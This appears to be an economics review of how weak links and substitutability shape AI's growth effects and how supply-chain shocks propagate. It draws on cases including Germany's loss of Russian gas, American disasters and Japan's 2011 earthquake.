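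The 87% figure depends on an unusual source, ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. It estimated that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated pace, their measured advantage over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

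Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation also speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. If machines improve only as fast as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slow case, whether such tasks exist makes no visible difference for 75 years, because many other tasks still hold growth back.

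*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, a summary of Jones's work on Conversable Economist (2026), adds that some weak links lie outside cognitive work. AI will not create more land or natural resources, and firms and governments may be slow to reorganise.

### Weak links within jobs and firms

The same logic applies inside a single job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe but may still produce an inedible meal. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task reduces the value of the others. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks and can spend more time on the rest when a machine takes one over.

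Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of only 0.3, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Using the machine improves the job even though it does its task worse than the worker did. Estimates that judge tasks one at a time would miss this gain.

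Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly, and that workers' pay can rise as long as some of their tasks are not automated. Widely used measures of exposure to AI add up the risk to each task, so they will overstate job losses when tasks are complements. In slides for a 2026 lecture, Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Automating the reading of scans has not removed the need for radiologists' other tasks.

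In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study work that consists of steps in a fixed order. A firm can have AI do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a person check only the final result. Checking therefore takes the same effort for a long chain as for a short one, but a longer chain is more likely to contain a mistake.

Suppose a job has two steps that each take a person 20 minutes by hand, or 40 minutes in total. Checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, whether it did one step or both, and if the check finds a mistake, the AI starts again. If the AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time, giving it one step takes an average of 15/0.7, or about 21 minutes of checking, compared with 20 minutes to do that step by hand. Giving it both steps takes an average of 15/0.49, or about 31 minutes, compared with 40 by hand. Automation therefore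 saves time only if the AI does both steps.

| AI's success rate per step | Both steps by hand | One step by AI | Both steps by AI | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 min | 50 min | 60 min | By hand |
| 60% | 40 min | 45 min | 42 min | By hand |
| 65% | 40 min | 43 min | 36 min | Both by AI |
| 70% | 40 min | 41 min | 31 min | Both by AI |

An improvement from 50% to 60% changes nothing at this firm, but between 60% and 65% the worker switches from doing everything to only checking. Demirer and colleagues argue that such thresholds can make a small gain in AI quality change jobs, skills and wages abruptly. The firm's costs don't jump at the threshold, however, because the two ways of working cost the same there. Customers would therefore see the price start to fall, while a contractor who had been doing both steps could lose the whole order at once. In a production network, such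 a shock may reach suppliers much more suddenly than customers.

The evidence for chains is more direct than the evidence for sudden changes. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupations with records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models, and found that the steps people gave to AI tended to be next to one another. Occupations whose AI-suitable steps were scattered through the day used AI for fewer of them. People were also more likely to use AI for a step in occupations where they used it for the neighbouring steps. A different AI model had put each occupation's steps in order, so any mistakes in the order would affect all three findings. None of the findings shows firms reorganising at a threshold.

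Even if each firm combines steps in fixed proportions, firms taken together can look much more flexible, because they adopt AI in different ways. Demirer and colleagues show that their combined output can then behave like that of an economy with a constant elasticity of substitution. On this account, the elasticity partly reflects how firms are organised, so a change in AI could alter it.

### Whether weak links speed up the risks

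Jones thinks weak links delay the large gains from AI but "may actually speed up the risks". The gains require automating the vast majority of weak links, while damaging a single link can cause large losses. His example of such damage is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The arithmetic supports the claim that damage to one link can be much larger than the gain from improving it. In the example with fixed jobs, unlimited software raises output by 21%, while losing nine-tenths of the software lowers it by 61%. This is the kind of calculation Baqaee and Farhi use. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts don't support the claim, because their model assumes that people never take back a task from machines and so cannot represent a failure that forces them to.

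The sales share can also be misleadingly low just when a failure would be worst, because an essential input can have a low share when it is cheap. Suppose that software becomes ten times as plentiful in the example. Its sales share drops from 17.6% to 2.1%, so a 10% loss of software would seem to reduce output by about 0.2%. But suppose firms have also dismissed the people who used to do the work, so that a failure leaves them with only a tenth of the software they had at the start. Output would then fall by 67%.

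The loss also depends on how long the failure lasts. A 61% fall in output that lasts one day removes about 0.17% of a year's output, while a permanent doubling of software adds 9.6% every year. The failure would have to last about eight weeks in a year to cancel that year's gain. Bankruptcies would add to the loss, and so would deaths, which are irreversible. This comparison therefore fits an escaped virus badly, and Jones is right to treat it as a danger of a different size.

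Attackers have weak links too. Spreading a dangerous virus takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill, even with advice from a very capable AI. Hacking has fewer such requirements, so AI could speed it up sooner. Defenders also depend on slow human work, since people have to test and install fixes for the flaws AI finds. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks on software that many firms share, and weaker for attacks on one company with many competitors or attacks that need a lot of physical work.

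### Whether AI will remove the weak links itself

Forecasts like Jones and Tonetti's assume slow progress on the remaining weak links, but some readers expect AI to overcome them much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across tasks, while companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also leaves out AI that specifically improves AI. If AI systems can act as digital workers, investment could increase their number quickly, directly easing the scarcity of human labour. Coey adds that AI may change the model's parameters, which Jones and Tonetti set from decades of past data.

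Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. In the fastest case in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they assume, and so expects growth of at least 30%.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates as AI removes weak links and becomes explosive when the last ones are gone, so they disagree with the optimists mainly about speed. By their estimates, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in American business as a whole, and about 4.2% in the computer industry. Automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 40 years at the first rate and about 16 at the second. For the optimists to be right, automation would have to go faster than it has even in the computer industry, and do so in care work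 and construction as well as in software. Past data can't rule that out, since no earlier machine could do research or write its own programs. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a theoretical reason for caution. In their model, machines learn tasks from data, and even when they eventually learn all of them, the share left to people shrinks ever more slowly.

Buyers also find replacements over time, with or without AI, as they sign new contracts, redesign products and retrain staff. The elasticity is therefore higher over ten years than over a week. This weakens the case for small gains but doesn't eliminate it. American industries had 66 years to adjust from 1948 to 2014, yet the sales shares of slowly improving industries still grew. Even over decades, replacing medical care with software is much harder than replacing one brand of software with another.

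Time to adjust helps much less with sudden losses. The gains from cheaper software last for decades, so the long-run elasticity applies to them. During a failure that lasts hours or weeks, buyers have only the substitutes they can get at once, and workers have no time to retrain. In the example, letting workers change jobs raises the gain from unlimited software from 21% to 47%. When productivity falls by nine-tenths, it also reduces the loss from 61% to 48%, but only if the failure lasts long enough for people to change jobs.

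## Whether supply networks break or adapt when an input fails

When a supplier stops delivering, its customers may have to stop production, and then so may their customers. This is called a cascade. An elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers can replace an input on average, but whether a failure spreads depends on particular firms, for example on whether a carmaker can get a certain part from another supplier. Some economists have built models in which a supply network works well until its links become slightly less reliable, and then collapses. Others stress that firms hold stocks, change suppliers and redesign their products. They can point to Germany, which lost its Russian gas in 2022 without the industrial collapse that many had predicted.

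### A network that tips

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) model firms that cannot buy their inputs off the shelf. For instance, Rolls-Royce developed an engine specially for Airbus's A380. Every product needs m different inputs, and a firm has n possible suppliers for each. Each link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. A link may fail because a shipment is late, a strike closes a factory or somebody misreads an order. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce.

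Let ρ be the chance that a firm can produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability xρ, because both the supplier and the link have to work. All n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xρ)ⁿ, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xρ)ⁿ. It needs all m inputs, which gives:

ρ = (1 − (1 − xρ)ⁿ)ᵐ

The same ρ appears on both sides because, in a network with very many layers, a firm's suppliers are in the same position as the firm.

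Suppose every product needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, so m = n = 2, and each link works with probability 27/32, or about 84.4%. Then ρ is 64/81, or about 79%. At that value, a given supplier delivers with probability 27/32 × 64/81 = 2/3. Both suppliers of an input fail 1/9 of the time, so the firm gets that input 8/9 of the time and both inputs (8/9)² = 64/81 of the time, which matches ρ.

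If the links are less reliable than 27/32, the only solution is zero. Each firm is then less likely to produce than its suppliers, so the share of firms that can produce falls with each layer until none can. The table shows this share by the number of layers of specially ordered inputs behind the firm.

| Chance that a link works | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
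| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | 79% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0 | 0 |

The sudden drop therefore occurs only when chains are very long. With ten layers, a fall in reliability from 85% to 84% lowers output by only 4 points, while a fall to 80% halves it. In a real network, chains end at some point in ordinary goods that anybody can buy, so output would fall steeply but not as abruptly as in the model.

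The cliff also depends on firms having customised links and needing several special inputs at every stage. If firms could buy from any supplier that was still working, only failures in their direct links to suppliers could stop them from producing, and 95% would produce at a link reliability of 84% and 92% at 80%. If each firm needs only one special input, there is no jump. With two possible suppliers for that input, the share of firms that can produce rises smoothly from zero as link reliability increases above 50%.

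### Why firms may stay close to the edge

Firms can pay to make their links more reliable by visiting suppliers, querying odd instructions or finding a second source. A planner choosing the reliability of every link would never stop near the threshold, because just above it a little more reliability brings a very large gain. Elliott and colleagues show that firms deciding for themselves may stop right next to it. A firm pays the full cost of its own links but shares the benefit with its customers and their customers. When its suppliers are already very reliable, it can also spend less on its links and still expect its inputs to arrive.

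The entry of new firms also moves the network toward the threshold. A reliable network is profitable, so more firms enter, competition lowers profits, and each firm has less reason to pay for reliable links. For a range of costs and profits, this process ends close to the threshold. This can happen even when firms know a shock may come, if they think it is unlikely enough.

Such a network copes well with separate failures at single firms, because they average out across many firms, but badly with a small loss of reliability in every link at once, as when banks lend a little less or courts take longer to enforce contracts. If one product is at the threshold, every product that needs it, directly or indirectly, collapses with it.

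Elliott and colleagues cite a 2000 fire at a Philips chip plant as evidence that firms depend on particular suppliers. The fire halted production at Ericsson and cost the phone maker hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down. These cases show that failures spread along customised links, but showing that an economy is near a threshold would take estimates of x, m and n for whole networks.

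### How much damage one firm could do

Tax records allow a more direct approach, because most rich countries charge value added tax on sales between firms and their tax authorities therefore know who sells to whom. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used such records to reconstruct the purchases between 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. It calculated an Economic Systemic Risk Index for each firm, which is the share of the country's production that would stop if the firm failed and no other firm replaced it as a supplier or customer.

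The calculation treats essential inputs differently from the rest. Suppose a tyre maker buys all its rubber, an essential input, from a firm with a tenth of the rubber market. Diem and colleagues assume that firms with small market shares are easy to replace, so if this supplier fails, rival producers make up most of the lost rubber and tyre production falls by about a tenth. Suppose the tyre maker also buys consulting, which makes up 5% of its purchases, from a firm with a tenth of the consulting market. Consulting is not essential in the short run, so losing this supplier reduces production by only about a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%.

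When several essential inputs run short, the scarcest one determines how much output is lost, while the effects of shortages in non-essential inputs add up. The drop in the tyre maker's output then spreads to its customers, and the drop in its orders spreads to its suppliers, until production stops falling.

In the scenario that Diem and colleagues consider realistic, the failure of any one of 32 Hungarian firms would put about 23% of national production at risk, while for 99.8% of firms the figure is less than 1%. The 32 are in industries such as energy, chemicals, electronics and vehicles, and some are small. About two-thirds depend so heavily on one another that if one fails, they all do. The rest supply this core, and a core firm could make such a supplier much less dangerous by finding a second source for the supplier's product.

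These results depend heavily on which inputs count as essential. If all inputs were essential, 66 firms would each put about 42% of production at risk, and if none were, no such group of firms would exist. The group of most dangerous firms also changes quickly, as 12 of its 32 members in 2016 had left a year later.

Two shocks that look identical in a sector-level input-output table can hit quite different parts of the economy, because firms in the same sector often buy from and sell to different industries. Diem and colleagues compared firms that make electronic components and found that 56% of pairs shared no input industry and 85% shared no customer industry.

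Diem and colleagues say their results strongly disagree with Hulten's theorem, because a firm's size does not predict the most extreme values of the index. However, the theorem describes a small change after everybody has adjusted, while the index describes a complete failure before anybody has signed a new contract. The index also leaves out prices, inventories and imports, although Hungary trades heavily with its neighbours. It is therefore better suited to finding firms worth examining than to forecasting losses. This matters because results from the index have informed government work on supply chains, according to *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), a paper on software for computing it.

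### When two firms fail together

Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, applied the same method to pairs of firms in Ecuador, using 2015 tax records of 86,385 firms. In the most extreme case, two firms failing separately would stop a combined 0.36% of total production, but if they failed at the same time they would stop 94%, or 257 times as much.

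A supplier can become impossible to replace when its rivals fail too. Suppose a small firm has 5% of the market for an essential part and is a large manufacturer's only supplier of it. If the small firm fails alone, its rivals still have 95% of the market, and the manufacturer loses only about 5% of its production. If a rival with 90% of the market also fails, the remaining firms have only 5%, the same share the small firm had. Under the rule that Fialkowski and colleagues use, the manufacturer then loses all its production, although it never bought anything from the larger rival.

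The most destructive pair of failures need not involve the two largest firms. In the network of firms that serve Ecuador's shellfish industry, the failure of the largest cargo handler would stop 6.5% of the network's production, and the failure of the fifth-largest would stop 0.2%. If both failed, 35% would stop, compared with 6.7% if the two largest failed. Destructive pairs can also come from different industries if both failures damage the same industry further downstream, as in 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs.

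Such pairs are rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the damage of the two separate failures, and counting this effect raises the average damage from a pair of failures by just 0.71%. These pairs would hardly matter if firms failed independently, but they matter when something disables many firms of one kind together or when an attacker chooses the targets.

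Fialkowski and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound. Firms in their model cannot outbid one another for scarce parts, draw on stocks or import replacements. The cascades might also take months, which would leave time to respond. Without these adjustments, the failure of any one of 64 firms in the model would stop more than 80% of Ecuador's production, which is hard to believe of any country that can import goods and reorganise its work.

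### Firms that change their suppliers

Firms replace suppliers all the time, even without a crisis. *The gradual evolution of buyer–seller networks and their role in aggregate fluctuations* estimates the benefit by recalculating the growth of a large set of firms as if none of their links had changed after 2003, and finds that average growth would have been lower. New links help firms avoid partners' troubles in a recession and share in their success in a boom. Because the calculation covers changes over years, it gives little idea of what firms can do within a week.

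Supply networks can collapse suddenly even when firms are free to change suppliers. Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Supply Chain Disruptions*, model firms that can start and end relationships with suppliers and customers. A customised relationship makes the partners more productive, and they bargain over how to divide the gain. In this model, a small shock can make output change abruptly, although output would change smoothly if firms organised their supply chains efficiently.

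An earlier version, *Firms, Failures, and Fluctuations*, explains how failures spread in such an economy. A change in productivity alters how much each firm earns from its relationships, and therefore which firms are close to closing. When a firm closes, its suppliers and customers lose what they gained from dealing with it, and some may close too. Adaptable firms can therefore make an economy either steadier or more fragile, depending on whether they find new partners before their old partners' troubles reach them.

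### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. As politicians argued over whether to stop buying it, many people feared a cascade in which a gas shortage would stop glassworks, then bottle makers, then producers of medicine, and finally hospitals. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%. Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, including David Baqaee, predicted a loss of 1% to 3% in the first year. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

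*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) explains why the forecasts differed so much. Gas was only about 1% of German spending. In a simple model that combines gas with everything else, the effect of losing 20% of the gas depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity between gas and other inputs | Loss of output if gas falls by 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% |
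| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.2% |

With an elasticity of 0.05, buyers can hardly replace gas, yet the loss is only about a seventh of what it would be with no substitution. Because gas is a small part of spending, firms need to replace only a little of it for the rest of the economy to keep working. Even if a glass furnace cannot run without gas, the country can import the glass.

Russia began to cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and closed the main pipeline at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Additional gas from Norway, the United States and other countries replaced about 33 of those 41 points. Germany also used 20% less gas than usual, with industry using 26% less, which left some gas to store. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry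 produced only slightly less. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated.

Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of how firms and households coped with the loss of Russian gas. The head of the chemicals company BASF had warned that stopping the gas could destroy the entire economy. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site and got it from its plants abroad and from other producers instead. Such imports stopped the shortage from spreading further down the supply chain. About 300 products account for some 90% of German industry's gas use, and firms trade many of them on world markets.

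Gas's share of spending offers another check on the forecasts. Like Baqaee and Farhi, Bachmann's group estimated the loss using the average of that share before and after the shock. They assumed that gas imports would fall by 30% and that gas would rise from 1.2% to 4.8% of national spending, which gives a loss of about 1%. The share actually rose to about 4%. By the same formula, a 12% loss would require Germans to spend roughly two-thirds of their money on gas. The formula is unreliable for changes that large, but it shows how extreme the highest forecasts were.

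Two of the three economists who wrote this assessment had also made the low forecast, so they were evaluating their own work. Actual growth also doesn't measure the loss compared with a year in which the gas had kept flowing. Still, if the cutoff had reduced output by 12%, the German economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is implausible. The evidence against a large cascade is strong, and Moll and colleagues say future studies should focus less on cascades and more on falling consumer spending, which the low forecast left out.

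The economist James Hamilton makes a related criticism in a published comment. A calculation like the one in the table assumes that all workers and machines stay busy, which rules out a recession from the start. He agrees that little of this happened in Germany, partly because households could turn down the heating without cutting other purchases.

Germany had some advantages that helped it adapt. The main cutoff came months after the forecasts, and firms and the government used the time to prepare. Moll and colleagues calculate that without the Russian gas bought from April to August, the country would still have finished the winter with its gas stores about 25% full, instead of the actual 65%. Mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas that Germans saved in 2022, and government policy mattered more. Households and firms received payments based on their past gas use, so they still saved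 the full market price on every unit they did not burn. Germany also lacked gas terminals of its own, but pipelines brought in gas from terminals in neighbouring countries.

### Why the evidence points in different directions

Norwegian gas is a close substitute for Russian gas, so Germany's loss of Russian gas tests whether failures cascade when many producers can supply the input. Elliott and colleagues instead model customised inputs, such as an engine that fits only one aircraft. Germany's experience is therefore good evidence that economists should not assume fixed input proportions across a whole economy, but weak evidence that a network of customised parts would adapt as well.

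Supply networks also take time to adapt. As with the shortage of integrated circuits, a loss can be many times larger before buyers and prices adjust than afterwards. Elliott and Jackson also show that this difference is larger for more complicated products. When disruptions are rare and random, the immediate loss grows in proportion to the number of production steps behind a product. After adjustment, the loss depends only on the cost of the disrupted inputs, which may be a small part of the product's price.

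Debt gives firms less time to adapt. In *Rigidity and default in production networks*, firms order inputs and borrow money before they know what will go wrong, and cannot change either decision later. A firm may then default because of problems at its suppliers, even if it has no production problems of its own. German firms had months to look for other inputs, and the state helped with their bills, so their experience does not show how many would have survived a sudden stop in supply without that help.

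The number of firms hit at once matters because most ways of adapting depend on someone else still having the input. BASF could import ammonia because plants in other countries were running normally. If the same shock had closed those plants, Germany could not have imported ammonia at any price. The manufacturer in the Ecuadorian model likewise cannot get its input when both the small supplier and its large rival fail.

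This evidence suggests that firms usually work around a failed input if it is a standard product, other producers can supply it, and the firms have months to prepare. A large cascade is most plausible when customers need a specialized input within days and the same event has also disabled its other suppliers.

### If an AI service fails

Suppose an AI service that many firms use to answer customers, check documents or write software stops working. Firms cannot store such a service as Germany stored gas, but they can postpone some of the work. A law firm that has its contracts checked in the evening instead of the morning loses very little, while a bank that cannot check payments for fraud may have to stop processing them. For work that cannot wait, firms depend on whatever substitutes they have already arranged.

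A second provider helps a great deal if the firm can switch to it immediately. Suppose a product needs two essential inputs at each of five layers, and each input has only one supplier. The product then depends on 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 links. If each link works 99% of the time, all 62 work at once only 54% of the time. With two independent suppliers for every input, the firm can produce about 99.98% of the time. But a second AI service does not help if it runs on the same failed cloud provider as the first.

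Whether firms can switch depends on how closely they have fitted their work to one model. A company that sends simple questions to any of several models is buying a commodity, much like gas. A company that has tested its procedures on one model, connected it to its records and obtained a regulator's approval for it has a customised link that is hard to replace, even if rival models are just as capable. The AI market could therefore look competitive to a first-time buyer while existing customers struggle to switch providers during an outage.

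The systemic risk index would probably understate the damage from an AI service failing. In their main scenario, Diem and colleagues treat all services as non-essential, which made sense for a tyre factory's consultants in 2017. If an AI service makes up 5% of a factory's purchases, classing it as essential multiplies the immediate loss by 20. For Ecuador, Fialkowski and colleagues used a survey of experts to decide which inputs each industry needs. To apply the index to AI, researchers would have to repeat such a survey regularly, because an input that firms are only trying out one year may be indispensable the next.

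### If AI drives a supplier out of business

A translation agency that loses customers to AI usually closes after months or years of falling sales, so its remaining customers have some warning. If it is the only one to close, they can go to another agency, and the effect on them is small. The agency's suppliers lose orders, but most can look for other buyers.

AI is unlikely to hurt just one agency, however, since customers of every agency can use the same models. Most customers leave because AI does the job well enough, and they lose nothing when the agencies close. The closures hurt those who still need human translators, for example for medical instructions that a qualified person has to sign. The remaining agencies may have no spare capacity for them, just as the Ecuadorian manufacturer cannot replace its small supplier once the larger rival has gone. Higher prices would then encourage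 some translators to return, but training new ones takes years.

The closures also make a later AI outage worse. A firm whose AI translator fails can send urgent work to an agency while agencies still exist, but once they have closed, the work stops. Closures and an outage that each seem harmless can therefore do serious damage together. A firm could guard against this by giving an agency a small regular contract, but it would pay every month while the agency's other customers also benefited from its survival. Firms in the model of Elliott and colleagues spend too little on reliable links for the same reason, so many firms will probably leave it to others to keep the agency open.

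## How far shocks have travelled in measured cases

The Hungarian and Ecuadorian figures come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about how firms respond when a supplier fails. Other economists have measured how hurricanes, an earthquake, a cyberattack and a surge of imports affected real firms. Their results are evidence on whether a shock still matters two or more steps from where it starts.

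It is hard to measure how far a shock travels because firms that trade with each other often share a region, an industry or a set of buyers, so their sales may fall together even if neither affects the other. Economists therefore look for an event that damaged some firms for reasons unrelated to their business, and compare those firms' trading partners with similar firms that had no damaged partner. If sales grow by 1% at firms with a damaged supplier and by 4% at similar firms without one, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 percentage points. This method misses any harm that both groups suffer. If the event also lowered every firm's growth by 2 points, the estimate would still be 3 points, although firms with a damaged supplier would have lost 5.

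### Four shocks to American industries

In *Networks and the Macroeconomy* (2015), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr traced four kinds of shock through an input-output table of 392 American industries. Chinese import competition and changes in federal spending affected demand, while productivity growth and new foreign patents, which indicate advances in technology abroad, affected supply. The VoxEU column on tyres and cars summarises this study.

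Imports may rise because an American industry is doing badly, so Acemoglu and colleagues used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own rise. They then estimated how an industry's growth responded to its own shock in the previous year and to shocks at its customers and suppliers. They weighted the customer and supplier shocks by entries of the Leontief inverse, so those estimates combine direct and indirect links.

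A rise in Chinese imports of one standard deviation, a fairly large change, lowered an industry's growth in value added by 3.4 percentage points. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. The same rise at all of the industry's customers lowered its growth by 7.6 points. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the effect over ten years if every manufacturing industry suffered such a shock once. An industry would lose 3.5% through its own shock alone and 22.1%, or 6.4 times as much, once lost orders from its customers were included.

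| Shock | Main direction | Total effect relative to own effect, value added | Same ratio, employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | To suppliers | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Federal spending | To suppliers | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Productivity | To customers | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Foreign patents | To customers | Not calculated | Not calculated |

These ratios are uncertain. The 15.6 is large mainly because its denominator, the estimated effect of an industry's productivity on its own value added, was small and imprecise. For Chinese imports, the standard model implies that the 3.4 and the 7.6 should be roughly equal, and the data reject this only weakly. If they were equal, the ratio would be about 3 instead of 6.4, and an industry would still lose about twice as much through the network as through its own shock.

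The productivity result is useful because it includes favourable shocks. When productivity rose by one standard deviation at all of an industry's suppliers, the industry's value added grew 6 points faster. Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about calling this link causal, because measured productivity also rises when factories are busier.

They also found that shocks spread between industries that tend to locate in the same places, perhaps as much as they spread through purchases, although these estimates were less stable. When a factory closes, nearby restaurants lose customers even if they sell the factory nothing, an effect that input-output tables leave out.

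### Disasters in the United States

Each estimate from industry data combines the effects of every step a shock travelled, so it can't show how many steps there were. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed individual firms instead. They studied 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013, mostly hurricanes, floods, blizzards and earthquakes, that each did more than $1 billion of damage and lasted less than 30 days. American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could tell which firms had a supplier in a disaster area.

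The study compared sales growth across 2,051 firms, at times when a disaster had struck a supplier and at times when none had. It left out pairs of suppliers and customers within 300 miles of each other, since one storm might damage both. Disasters at former or future suppliers that were not trading with the firm at the time had no effect, which suggests that the supply link itself caused the losses.

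Sales growth at the damaged suppliers fell by about 4 to 5 percentage points for four quarters. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, starting about three quarters after the disaster, and returned to normal within two years. It did not rise above normal afterwards, so customers seem to have lost the sales rather than postponed them. Customers whose suppliers held large inventories were affected about a quarter later than others.

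These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. If customers spent a fixed share of their costs on each input, as in the Cobb-Douglas model, a 4% loss at such a supplier would lower a customer's output by about 0.1%. The observed loss was at least 20 times as large, which is consistent with firms being barely able to replace these inputs within a few months.

Barrot and Sauvagnat tested this explanation by separating suppliers of specific inputs, which are hard to replace, from other suppliers, using three measures of specificity.

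| How a specific supplier differs | Customer's loss if a specific supplier suffers a disaster | Customer's loss if another supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| It sells differentiated goods rather than standard ones | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends a lot on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| It has many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

The disasters did not reduce specific suppliers' sales by more than other suppliers', so the difference comes from how easily customers could replace each kind of supplier.

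When a disaster struck one supplier, the customer's other suppliers also lost 3.8 points of growth, even though the disaster had not touched them. A carmaker that cannot get gearboxes builds fewer cars and orders fewer seats. Again, most of the effect came from disasters at specific suppliers. The head of Ford warned about this kind of harm in 2008, although in his example the shock began with a customer.

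Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that suppliers lost $246 billion of sales and their customers lost $580 billion, or about $2.40 for each dollar the suppliers lost. This ratio doesn't measure lost GDP, because a carmaker's lost sales include the value of the parts it did not buy. The main sample contains only large listed companies and suppliers that make at least 10% of their sales to one customer, although another dataset without that threshold gave similar results.

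Barrot and Sauvagnat also looked at firms whose suppliers' suppliers had suffered a disaster. These firms grew more slowly, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In these data, the shock clearly reached direct customers and those customers' other suppliers, and may have gone no further.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami and a nuclear accident at Fukushima. The four worst-affected prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points. National growth fell by about 0.4 points, though other events may have contributed.

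Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a credit agency that covers about half of Japan's firms, including nearly all of those with more than five employees. Each firm lists its suppliers and customers, so they could count how many steps separated it from the 20,861 firms in the disaster area. They excluded every firm headquartered in the four prefectures, then compared firms one to four steps away with firms in the same industry and prefecture at least five steps away.

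The table gives the loss of sales growth in the year after the earthquake, in percentage points. The last two columns cover only firms with a single plant, which could not have had a factory in the disaster area.

| Steps from the disaster area | Toward customers | Toward suppliers | Toward customers, single-plant firms | Toward suppliers, single-plant firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
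| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The shock faded slowly, especially toward customers. If each firm had passed on half of its loss, 3.8 points would have shrunk to about 0.5 by the fourth step. One likely reason for the slower decline is that a firm several steps away can receive losses from more than one affected supplier. The comparison group may also play a part, because firms that far from everyone else may be unusual in other ways. Carvalho and colleagues stopped at four steps because a fifth would have left very few firms to compare with. They controlled for age, size, number of trading partners and distance from the disaster area, and found no significant difference between the groups in the year before the earthquake.

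Power cuts affected many firms near the disaster, but they don't seem to explain the pattern. The shortages stayed in eastern Japan, because its electricity grid runs at a different frequency from western Japan's and little power can pass between them. Yet western firms with customers or suppliers in the disaster area lost about as much as the national average for such firms. When Carvalho and colleagues reassigned the links between firms at random and repeated the calculation, the effect disappeared, as it should if the real links were spreading the shock.

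The losses at suppliers would not occur in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where a supply shock does not travel upstream. Carvalho and colleagues explain them with two elasticities of substitution. They estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and machinery, so a firm that had lost machines spent a smaller share of its budget on inputs. They estimate 1.18 between different inputs, so customers moved some spending from damaged firms to their rivals, which further reduced orders to the damaged firms' suppliers.

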